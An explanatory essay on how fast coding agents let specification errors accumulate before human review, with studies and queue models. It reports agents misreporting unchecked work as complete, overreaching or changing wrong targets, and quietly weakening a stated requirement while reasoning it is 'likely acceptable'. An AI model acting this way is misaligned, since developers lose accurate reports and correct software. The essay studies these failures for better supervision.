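# Why fast AI code generation can outpace a developer's ability to catch specification errors, and how supervision has to adapt

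## How software is specified, written and reviewed, and what coding agents changed

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the files that make up a program), edits those files, runs commands and tests, and reports back when it judges the request complete. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. An agent can write thousands of lines before any person looks at them. If it has misunderstood the request, the program may run without faults and still be the wrong one. A mismatch between what people wanted and what the builder took the task to be is called a specification error. These errors are much older than AI, and development teams had ways of catching them. Many of those ways were informal, and they depended more than anyone had planned on people writing code slowly.

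### One feature, from idea to release

The owner of a small online shop wants customers to be able to delete their accounts. The owner expects the shop to erase what it holds about the person (name, e-mail address, delivery addresses and saved payment card) but keep the invoices, because the bookkeeping depends on them. Both expectations are requirements, meaning things the software must do or respect, as the people who want the software understand them. A requirement exists even if nobody writes it down. The owner may never have stated the one about invoices, because it is obvious to anyone who does the shop's accounts.

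A specification states requirements that a developer can build from and check code against. It may be a paragraph of prose, a set of examples or a formula in logic. For the shop, it could read: "When a customer confirms deletion, erase the personal data and keep all invoices." Invoices normally carry the customer's name and address, so this leaves open whether to erase those details from them too. Only the owner can settle that, perhaps after talking to the accountant. In spec-driven development, teams agree on a text like this before an agent writes any code. In other projects, a developer may start from a single line and ask about the rest while working.

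The developer then writes the code along with tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for account deletion might create a customer with one invoice, delete the account, and check that the customer's address is gone and the invoice is still there. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) counts tests as the lightest form of formal specification, because each one fixes what the code should do in one concrete case. Tests cover only finitely many cases, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

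When the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change and decides what happens to it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. The author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who inspect the changes and comment on particular lines. The author answers and revises until the reviewers accept the pull request or someone closes it. The practice grew out of code inspection, a heavier procedure with structured meetings and fixed roles such as moderator. Teams use review to find defects, spread knowledge of the code and give several people a sense of owning it. Once the reviewers accept the change, the developer merges it into the shared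 codebase, and the shop can release the new version to its customers.

### Building the product right, and building the right product

Software engineers have long distinguished two ways this process can go wrong. The code may not do what its builder intended, or the builder may not have intended what people wanted. Checking for the first problem is called verification ("Are we building the product right?"), and checking for the second is called validation ("Are we building the right product?").

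An implementation error occurs when code fails to do what the developer intended. For example, a developer may mean to erase every delivery address, but the routine stops after the first one. The developer knows what should have happened, and a test with two addresses exposes the fault. In a specification error, the developer's understanding of what the code should do is itself wrong. If the developer mistakenly believes that "delete" means closing the account to further use, the code can do exactly that, and the developer has no reason to look for a fault.

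Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the small example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." One reader takes this to mean that one copy of each number should stay, so that the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Another takes it to mean that any number occurring more than once should be removed entirely, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Either program is correct under its own reading, and studying the code won't reveal which reading the user had in mind. In software testing, a trusted source of the right answer is called an oracle. A computer can compare code with a specification thousands of times a day, but Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for whether the specification itself is correct.

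The builder's intention determines which of the two kinds an error is, but a specification error is much easier to catch if someone has written that intention down. If the shop's specification had included the words "erase the personal data", a reviewer who had never met the owner could have compared the code with them and seen the conflict. With only "let customers delete their account", the reviewer would have had to guess whether the owner wanted the data erased.

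### The same request, given to an agent

Now the owner has a coding agent and types that bare request, "let customers delete their account." The agent reads the codebase and finds the shop's customer table in the database. It adds a field to each record that marks the account as active or inactive. It puts a "Delete my account" button on the settings page, makes the button set the field to inactive, and changes the sign-in page so that inactive customers cannot sign in. It writes tests that create a customer, press the button and confirm that signing in now fails. The tests pass, and the agent reports the feature as complete.

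The agent has built a switch that deactivates an account, so the name, the addresses and the payment card are still in the database. The invoices have survived, so the program meets half of the owner's requirement, though by luck. A developer who didn't know what the owner wanted might well have made the same choice, because invoices usually point to a customer record, and deleting that record could break the invoices or delete them too.

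The passing tests are weak evidence that the code does what the owner wanted, because the agent derived both from the same reading of the request. A test that searched the database for the customer's address after deletion would have failed, but writing it requires somebody who knows that the address had to be removed. Trying the feature by hand does not help much either, because an owner who presses the button sees the account close and the sign-in fail, exactly as with a real deletion. This is a silent miss, a request that an agent reports as done although the result is wrong and nothing has flagged it.

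### What slow writing used to do

A human developer given the same sentence could have made the same mistake, but less code would have existed by the time someone noticed. Working by hand, the developer goes through the customer table field by field and soon has to decide what to do about the old orders. The decision is awkward enough that the developer messages the owner, whose answer ("keep the invoices, but everything else has to go") exposes the misunderstanding while the feature is still a few dozen lines long. Lahiri makes the general point that human developers resolve ambiguities through domain knowledge and conversation. Writing code by hand was slow enough to leave plenty of time for that conversation. The detection delay, the time between a wrong assumption entering the work and someone noticing it, could still run to days, but a developer wrote relatively little code in that time.

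Code review also benefited from this slowness. In *Agentic Code Review*, an essay based on his own practice as a software engineer, Osmani (2026) attributes the success of review to "a happy accident of relative speed". Experienced engineers could read a change faster than their junior colleagues could write it, so review kept up with writing. Team members also learned how the whole system fitted together by reading one another's changes. The author of a change knew why it was written that way, so a reviewer who didn't understand it could ask.

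Code review was flawed before coding agents. Newman and colleagues list slow reviews and overlarge changes among the established complaints about it, and plenty of human-written software shipped and turned out not to be what its users wanted. Still, the speed at which people wrote code, relative to how fast they could read it, roughly limited how far unread work could get ahead of reviewers. Osmani observes that people read no faster now than before, while an agent writes a thousand lines in less time than he needs for a paragraph.

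### From autocomplete to agents

The first widely used AI coding tools, which followed OpenAI's 2021 Codex model, worked as autocomplete. Lahiri recounts that they suggested a line or a small block of code, and the developer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. The developer was still the author and knew what the code was for. If the tool guessed that purpose wrong, the developer was already looking at the suggestion and only had to reject it.

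Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how coding changed for the company's staff. Until 2023 they wrote their code themselves. Over the next two years they had chatbots produce short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. From 2025, agents wrote and edited code in place, sometimes entire files. By mid-2026 agents were also running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. Over this period, models became able to complete longer tasks. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours.

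With each step, the amount of work a person accepts or rejects at once grew, from a line to a snippet, then a file, then a feature with its tests. Lahiri says the human role has moved from author to supervisor. In "vibe coding", a term from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, people describe what they want and take the code with little or no reading. Lahiri thinks even "supervisor" is too strong for that role and describes the person as a passive consumer.

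According to Anthropic, people in engineering now supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. This helps when the goal is clearly stated, but the shop owner's request was ambiguous. The owner would say that erasing personal data was part of the goal. The agent had only the wording of the request, so it treated the meaning of "delete" as a detail of the method and decided it without asking.

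### How much code agents now write

Before Anthropic released a first version of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions, according to Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line.

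Output per engineer has also risen. The number of lines an Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, as the models worked on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

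The jump from eight to 45 within one quarter is large enough to suggest that the two numbers may count different things. The June figure describes the typical engineer, while the October figure is an average, which a few people running many agents at once can raise. Anthropic also did not define "contribution" in the prospectus, so it could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and did not state how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain in productivity, and when it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI multiplied their output by about four. Volume still matters for the problem of misunderstood requests, because somebody has to check every line, or decide not to, whether or not the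 line is useful.

Anthropic sells coding agents and uses them heavily, so it is probably near the top of the range. Google is not far behind. The news site The Decoder, quoted by Human Progress, reported that AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. Agent use has also grown among the wider public. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic noted that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

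Deciding what code should do is a separate task from writing it. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how much of its AI research and development AI performs. Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The measure covers research as well as programming, so it is not exactly comparable to the share of code that AI writes, which is more than 90 percent. But the gap between the two figures suggests that in much of the work, a person still has an aim and an agent has to understand it from what the person tells it.

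In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company, and 322 who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding answered questions on how their reviewing had changed. Of these, 71 percent agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Asked whether they now put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, 56 percent agreed and 15 percent disagreed. In interviews, developers attributed the shift to higher-level concerns to AI tools, which now remove many low-level faults before a person reviews the code, though some also felt pushed into it by the amount of code waiting for them.

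## How an agent turns an incomplete request into the wrong program

The shop's deactivation switch came about in four steps: the request left a gap, the agent filled it with a plausible default, it left the choice out of its report, and its tests were consistent with that choice. Researchers have measured each step, mostly on small tasks, and two large collections of recorded sessions show how often developers encounter the resulting programs.

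### Filling the gaps

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the code implements but the request does not state, when a different choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently. One example is the assumption that deleting an account means deactivating it.

Wu gives the example of a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, a code that keeps the user signed in. A typical answer has fewer than a dozen lines and makes at least five assumptions. It scrambles passwords with MD5, a weak method, and issues tokens that never expire. It keeps the list of signed-in users in memory, so a restart signs everyone out. It raises a bare error after three failed attempts and searches the user records one by one. A test that signs in with the right password passes despite all five. Across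 180 small tasks with ambiguous requests, Wu counted an average of 3.8 such assumptions per task and never fewer than two. Most concerned routine matters, such as what input to expect or how to signal an error. Only 3 percent of the tasks involved an assumption about security, though one can be enough to make a system unsafe.

Whether a gap in the request stops the work depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with one part removed or made ambiguous. When that part was the goal, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents paused to ask for the information. When it was a constraint, a condition the work has to respect, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73. A missing goal therefore tends to cause a visible failure, while a missing constraint, such as the owner's unspoken rule about keeping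 the invoices, tends to produce a finished program that breaks the rule.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied the same behaviour in the running and maintenance of software systems. They built 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a codebase or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague, without changing the correct action. They concluded that vague wording "does not mainly make agents fail; it makes them guess." Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted changed the wrong object or went further than the task required. (The abstract gives the same range for all runs.) Agents chose wrong targets mainly because of references such as "the old one", which fitted several objects. The researchers modelled the tasks on real incidents and let the agents run commands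 without approval, so ordinary feature work probably goes wrong less often.

### Asking and reporting

An agent can prevent a wrong guess by asking first, or limit the damage by stating the guess afterwards. The best evidence on asking comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents. The sessions come from developers of public projects who chose to install Entire.io, a tool that records each session and links it to the code the developer later committed. The September 2026 version of the dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 repositories.

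Claude Code, the agent in about 69 percent of these sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in roughly 3 percent of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response). The rate rose to 6.8 percent when the user wanted code written or changed. Many prompts need no question, and Baumann and colleagues did not count how many contained a gap worth asking about, so these figures don't show how many more questions the agent should have asked.

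Agents' reports also leave out much of the information the agents can give when asked. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, had agents work on 37 problems from real codebases, then generated 4,799 questions about the work, including failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. A model that read the full record answered 92.7 percent correctly, and a model that read only the agent's reports answered 52.0 percent. The agents themselves answered 93.6 percent when asked directly. In one run, the agent had worked out that a password change could, on some sites, cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this, so a supervisor had no reason to ask about the risk, although asking could have revealed it.

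The questions covered the state of the work in general, and only some were about assumptions. Assumptions may be even harder to recover, because an agent that never recognised "delete" as ambiguous cannot report the assumption it made. Reading the code doesn't help much either. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that finished code gives little indication of which assumptions the developer made and which the agent added.

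*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. That low share is not alarming in itself, because a good summary leaves out most of the files an agent opened. But the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a developer could not have used it as a warning.

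Leaving things out is also different from lying about them. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups in small codebases where a shortcut could pass for finished work. Over 12 runs each, most set-ups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. An honest agent can still leave out part of a request without saying so, because it interpreted "delete" to mean what it built.

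### Tests written from the same reading

Agents usually test their work before reporting it. Sion and April (2026) explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?* why this may not help. The agent derives both the program and the tests from its own interpretation of the specification, then repairs the program until the tests pass. If that interpretation differs from the specification, the program can pass the tests even though both are inconsistent with the specification. In the shop, any repair the agent makes brings the code closer to a working deactivation switch.

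*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much earlier code affects the tests a model writes. The researchers had five models write short Python programs and kept the ones that ran but gave some wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests either in the conversation where the faulty program had appeared or in a new conversation with only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, and tests written from the description alone caught 25 percent.

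In a related experiment, the models received the code, the description or both. Adding the description to the code improved detection by only about 2 points, which suggests the models mostly followed the code once they could see it. Neither the number of tests nor their coverage (the share of the program's lines that the tests run) explained the differences. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and also covers it. A team that judges generated tests by passes and coverage will therefore rate such a test highly.

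Fresh tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately picked hard-to-find faults. A second reader may also make the same guess as the first about an ambiguous request. If most programmers would take "delete" to mean "deactivate", a model that has never seen the code might too.

Clear specifications can prevent the problem. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, each from a specification of ten requirements. All 15 programs were correct, so there was no misreading to carry over into the tests. In one specification, they deliberately left five points open, including whether an empty identifier was valid. The builder never raised that question in any run, although separate verifiers working from the specification alone usually did.

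### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

These experiments used tasks that researchers had chosen. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines misunderstandings in everyday work, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dated between September 2024 and April 2026. Most of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had published with their code, and 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the two studies share some data.

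GPT-5.4 read each full session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Every episode had to include quotations from the conversation. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported the claim, which cut 29,896 candidate episodes to 16,118. Two human experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine. The model also labelled each episode by kind of failure and by cause. Its labels matched the experts' in 84 percent of checked cases for kind of failure and 72 percent for cause.

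| Kind of failure | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-report | Misreported the state of its own work | 22.58% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code for the right task | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the codebase or a technical problem | 11.56% |
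| Overreach | Did more than the developer had asked | 10.20% |
| Execution error | Ran malformed commands or used wrong paths | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an episode can have several labels.

Misread intent is the closest match to a specification error. Tang and colleagues traced 44.10 percent of misread-intent episodes, or about 12 percent of all episodes, to an underspecified instruction. In one, a developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, in which more items load as the user moves down the page. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that there was no need to, because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination". The developer had apparently expected buttons or page numbers.

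In constraint violations, by contrast, the developer had stated the requirement. One developer wanted a minimal database change that only allowed empty values in one column, but the agent produced a full migration procedure. The model labeled failure to follow an instruction as the cause of 73.68 percent of these violations.

Agents' inaccurate self-reports usually claimed that partial or unchecked work was complete. One developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a task was finished, and it reported that ten out of ten parts were in place. The developer's next message was an error caused by a missing database column. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to the gap between what an agent actually did and the broader outcome it reported. The agent may have done everything it listed without confirming that the feature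 worked.

In 90.5 percent of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. But few conversations showed a problem being resolved, and in 91 percent of those that did, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. Objections per user message fell over the period. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the share of faulty implementations and wrong diagnoses shrank.

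Tang and colleagues could find only misunderstandings that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation. They missed any that the developer fixed silently or never noticed, so the mix of actual errors may differ from the shares they report. A developer who has just said "don't ask for confirmation" will notice when the agent asks anyway. But the shop owner sees the account close as expected and has no reason to complain, so the study would not include the deactivation switch.

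### Pushback and discarded code

SWE-chat measures friction more broadly. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts. Pushback includes reports that something is broken, demands to undo a change, and corrections. Some corrections came from users changing the requirements partway through, so a correction does not necessarily mean the agent misread the request. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 percent of test cases.

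Published accounts differ on how much agent-written code developers keep. Tang and colleagues cite 44 percent, from SWE-chat's first release in April 2026. In the September version, Baumann and colleagues report that 59.4 percent of all the lines agents produced survived into commits, or 65.4 percent if lines the agent later rewrote are left out. Between the two releases, the dataset grew from 205 to 707 repositories and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent, so the increase does not necessarily mean that agents improved. Both versions probably overstate survival, because a session usually goes unrecorded if the user abandons all of its output.

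The survival rate of code is also a poor measure of whether it did what the user wanted. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, users kept 65.0 percent of the agent's lines, compared with 55.9 percent in sessions where the user and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Code that fails to do what the user wanted still counts as surviving if nobody notices the error and removes it.

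### Three causes that need different remedies

A program can differ from what the user wanted because the user left something out, because the user had not yet decided, or because the agent ignored what the user said. Each case needs a different response. Their relative frequency is unknown, because Tang and colleagues' category of underspecified instructions combines omissions and undecided questions, and their model could not determine a cause for 27 percent of episodes.

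If the user left something out, the information exists and the agent only has to obtain it. The shop owner knows the invoices must stay and can say so in one sentence. A written specification would have captured the rule, and so would a well-chosen question asked early enough to help. The agent could also list its assumptions for the owner to correct.

Asking a question helps much less when the user has not yet decided. Suppose the owner has never considered whether old invoices should keep the names of customers who have left. If asked, the owner may answer hastily just to let the work continue. The agent would help more by showing the owner an invoice with the name removed, or by leaving that part unbuilt until the accountant has replied. In the SWE-chat logs, a language model judged that users reversed their overall goal in 4.6 percent of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the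 code and in 8.0 percent of the others. More often, users kept the same goal and corrected details. The logs do not show whether these users had the details in mind from the start or recognised them only when they saw the result.

Adding detail to a request does not help when the agent ignores the detail already there. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how this can happen even when an agent has considered the right solution. In one task, a function had to repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had already converted correctly. The agent first planned, correctly, to apply new data only to the failed fields. It then switched to a design that could also overwrite the good fields, because it wanted to keep some error messages that the task had not mentioned. In its reasoning,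 it called the new design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of the 69 tests used to grade it.

Wang and Zhang found four kinds of reasons for such switches. The agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some of the cases it covers will never arise, settle for a weaker version, or decide that it conflicts with another requirement. Asking the agent to look for its own mistakes does little, because it still accepts the reason that led to them. In a single run over 113 long programming tasks, an agent solved 44.2 percent when it reviewed its own plan and 43.4 percent when it didn't.

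In the alternative approach, the agent receives a message just before it writes code. The message is presented as coming from the people who wrote the task. They say they may revise the description and ask where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. The agent can then report its departures from the description as advice rather than admit to an error. A further message tells it that the description will not change and has it check each reported choice against the text. Averaged over four runs, this raised the share of solved tasks from 44.3 to 50.2 percent. About half the tasks still failed, so someone has to compare the result with the original request.

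### When an incomplete request is good enough

One objection is that incomplete requests are normal and often efficient. People discover what they want by seeing a result, and a quick first version could save them the time of writing down every detail in advance. Tang and colleagues themselves observe that developers rarely give agents a complete specification, and instead refine their requests turn by turn as they see what the agent produces. Wu counted nearly four assumptions in a typical small task, and a user who had to approve every one would soon stop reading them.

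An agent's guesses are also often right. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often met the ones left out of the prompt. Putting every requirement into one prompt made the results worse, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. Newer models may cope better. Most sessions in SWE-chat also went reasonably well. A language model rated their success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5 percent of them at least 50, although the data largely omits sessions that users abandoned.

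The objection holds where the user looks at the result soon and can see what is wrong with it. The developer who wanted pagination noticed the infinite scroll immediately, and correcting a short request may well have been quicker than writing a specification. But the shop owner can't tell from trying the account-deletion feature that the address is still in the database, and signing in doesn't show how a site stores its passwords. A correct guess may not stay correct either, because in the 2025 experiments models met unstated requirements inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when the model was updated. The shop owner can leave the wording of the "Delete my account" button until there is a page to look at, but has to state the rule about personal data in the request.

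## Why faster generation means more code exists before anyone notices

An agent that takes "delete" to mean "deactivate" keeps working on that reading until somebody stops it. How much code it writes in the meantime depends on how fast it writes and how long the mistake goes unnoticed. Coding agents write faster than people, and they can also delay the discovery of mistakes because the same human reviewers have more code to check.

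### Rate times delay

The code built on a wrong assumption is the product of two quantities:

code built on the assumption = generation rate × detection delay

Suppose a developer writes 25 lines an hour by hand, and someone checks the work four hours after a wrong assumption enters it. By then there are 100 lines to reconsider. If an agent writes 3,000 lines an hour and someone checks after one hour, there are 3,000 lines to reconsider, even though the check came three hours earlier. To keep the total at 100 lines, the person would have to check after two minutes.

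The product is an upper limit on the amount of code that has to change. Some of the 3,000 lines, such as the styling of the settings page, would be the same under either meaning of "delete", but somebody has to go through the code to find out which. The agent can write replacements as fast as it wrote the originals, so much of the work falls to the person who has to read the code and decide what to change.

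The generation rate is an average over the whole delay. If the agent finishes after an hour and gets no more work, the total stays at 3,000 lines even if the review comes two days later. But a developer who wants to benefit from the agent's speed will start it on the next task, and if that task uses the account-deletion code, the total keeps growing. When several agents build on the same assumption at once, their rates add up.

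When an error is caught in code review, the delay between the wrong assumption and its discovery has three parts: the time until the pull request is opened, the wait for a reviewer, and the review itself. Faster generation shortens the first part but can lengthen the wait.

### How a review queue grows

A simple queue model shows how changes can wait for review even when a team has spare capacity. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 8. If the changes arrived at even intervals and each took a tenth of a day to review, none would wait. In practice, several arrive together or one takes all morning, and the others have to wait.

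The average time a change spends in the system, from submission to the end of its review, follows from two observations. A new change finds some number of changes ahead of it, and the reviewer has to finish those and then the new one. With a capacity of 10 a day, each takes a tenth of a day on average, so:

time in system = (changes ahead + 1) / capacity

The number of changes in the system also depends on how long each one stays there. If 8 arrive each day and each stays for half a day, about 4 are present at any moment. Queueing theorists call this Little's law:

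changes in system = arrivals × time in system

Putting the second equation into the first and solving for the time gives:

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

What matters is therefore the spare capacity, and a small rise in arrivals can use up most of it. With capacity for 10 changes a day, the model gives these averages:

| Arrivals per day | Average time in system | Changes in system |
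|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | No stable average | Grows by 2 a day |

Increasing arrivals by 19 percent, from 8 to 9.5 a day, quadruples the average time a change spends in the system, from half a day to two days. Developers submit an average of 19 other changes in that time, up from 4, so nearly five times as many changes could build on a mistake before its review ends. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. After 20 working days it reaches 40 changes, or four days of reviewing.

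In the model, one reviewer, or a team that works as one, takes changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive randomly and independently. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary widely around their average. The arrival rate and review capacity stay constant. Every change passes after a single review, and nobody withdraws one because the wait is too long.

Real teams break all of these assumptions. A developer may start six agents before lunch and receive six pull requests at once, and such bunching makes waits longer than the formula gives. But developers also hold work back when the queue is long, and managers assign more reviewers, which shortens waits. Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading less carefully, but any error they miss as a result takes longer to detect, because the next chance to notice it may come only when the software is in use. The model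 is useful for showing that waits barely rise with workload while a team has plenty of slack and rise steeply when it has little, but it is much less useful for predicting a particular team's wait.

### What happened at firms that adopted agents

The most detailed evidence on real review queues comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, whose software lets firms track their engineering teams' activity. The records cover code changes on GitHub, tasks in the project-tracking program Jira, calendar entries and the use of AI coding tools, so the economists could follow work from the first line of code to its release.

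They have published several versions, and the estimates differ. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million recorded events up to March 2026. The November version covers 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million events up to August 2026, according to Woodruff's (2026) newsletter essay *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

Both versions use a staggered difference-in-differences design. If one firm adopts coding agents in March and a similar firm adopts them in September, the economists can compare how review times change at each firm between those dates. Subtracting one change from the other removes any trend that affects both firms equally, such as an industry-wide slowdown. The economists then combine many such comparisons across different adoption dates.

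The method depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths if neither had adopted agents. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by describing how firms buy such tools. A firm first gathers information, obtains security and legal approval and runs a small trial. The time this takes varies for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. But because they did not assign agents to firms at random, they cannot guarantee that the assumption holds.

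The table gives the estimated effects of adopting agents. The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article whose other figures match the paper.

| Outcome | November version (655 firms) | August version (718 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% | +23% |
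| Review time per pull request | +56.1% (submission to approval) | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% | +35% |
| Finished work (resolved Jira issues) | +13.7%, borderline | Small rise, not significant |

Most of the November estimates are larger than the August ones, and the estimate for finished work exceeds the 12 percent increase that the economists had set as the upper limit in August. The later data include five more months, during which agents improved, and a different set of firms. Either could explain the change. Both versions show a large rise in code, a smaller rise in pull requests, longer reviews and much less growth in finished work.

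A team normally resolves a Jira issue once the code for it is in use. A count of resolved issues would miss extra work if firms with agents had taken on bigger tasks instead of more of them, so for the August version the economists trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. They found no sign that issues had grown.

Earlier AI coding assistants, such as autocomplete, had much weaker effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, and neither effect was statistically significant. All these estimates cover whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools, so the effect on an individual heavy user is probably larger.

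The November version separates the delay into two parts. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer once it had begun. The longer wait fits the queue model. The longer review breaks one of the model's assumptions, because if each change takes more of a reviewer's time, the team's capacity falls as arrivals rise. In the illustrative queue, reviews that took 58.5 percent more of the reviewers' working time would cut capacity from 10 changes a day to about 6, fewer than the 8 that arrive. The real loss may be smaller, since the time a review stays open may include time the author spends making revisions.

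Revisions add to the load too. In the August version, according to Pipeline Mag, reviewers asked for changes on about 13 percent of pull requests before adoption, and adopting agents raised that share by 12 percentage points. If every pull request sent back needs one more full review, the 8 new changes a day in the illustrative queue produce 9 reviews at the old share and 10 at the new one. Ten reviews a day is the team's entire capacity, reached without any increase in new changes.

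These firms produced code faster and also took longer to approve it, so the two effects multiply. With 44 percent more code and 56.1 percent more time between submission and approval, a firm writes about 2.2 times as much code while an average change awaits approval. The August estimates give about 1.9 times. This calculation from averages is rough, and much of that code is unrelated to the waiting change, but it suggests how much more work can accumulate before a reviewer catches a mistake that no one else will notice.

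### Other measurements of the same gap

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a second group of economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), found a similar pattern in different data. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who used AI tools with comparable developers who did not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the small saved changes that record a developer's work, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

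The drop is even steeper from lines of code to releases. The technology news site IT Brew reports from the same research that agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the drop to stages of production that still depend on people. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* lists reviewing changes and launching apps among those stages. A launch can be late for many reasons, so these figures are weaker evidence about review than the direct measurements of waiting time.

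Jellyfish offered other explanations when it described a preliminary version of the Harvard study. Firms may use the time they save for more testing or for repairing old code, keep agents away from their most important features, or lose time gathering requirements and coordinating teams. Any of these could limit finished work even without a review queue, but they don't easily explain why a pull request now waits longer for a reviewer.

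### Bigger changes at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9 percent in significant lines. The number of changes per developer per month grew by 51 percent, and Meta attributes more than 80 percent of that increase to AI agents. If both averages describe the same kind of change, each developer's monthly volume of code roughly tripled.

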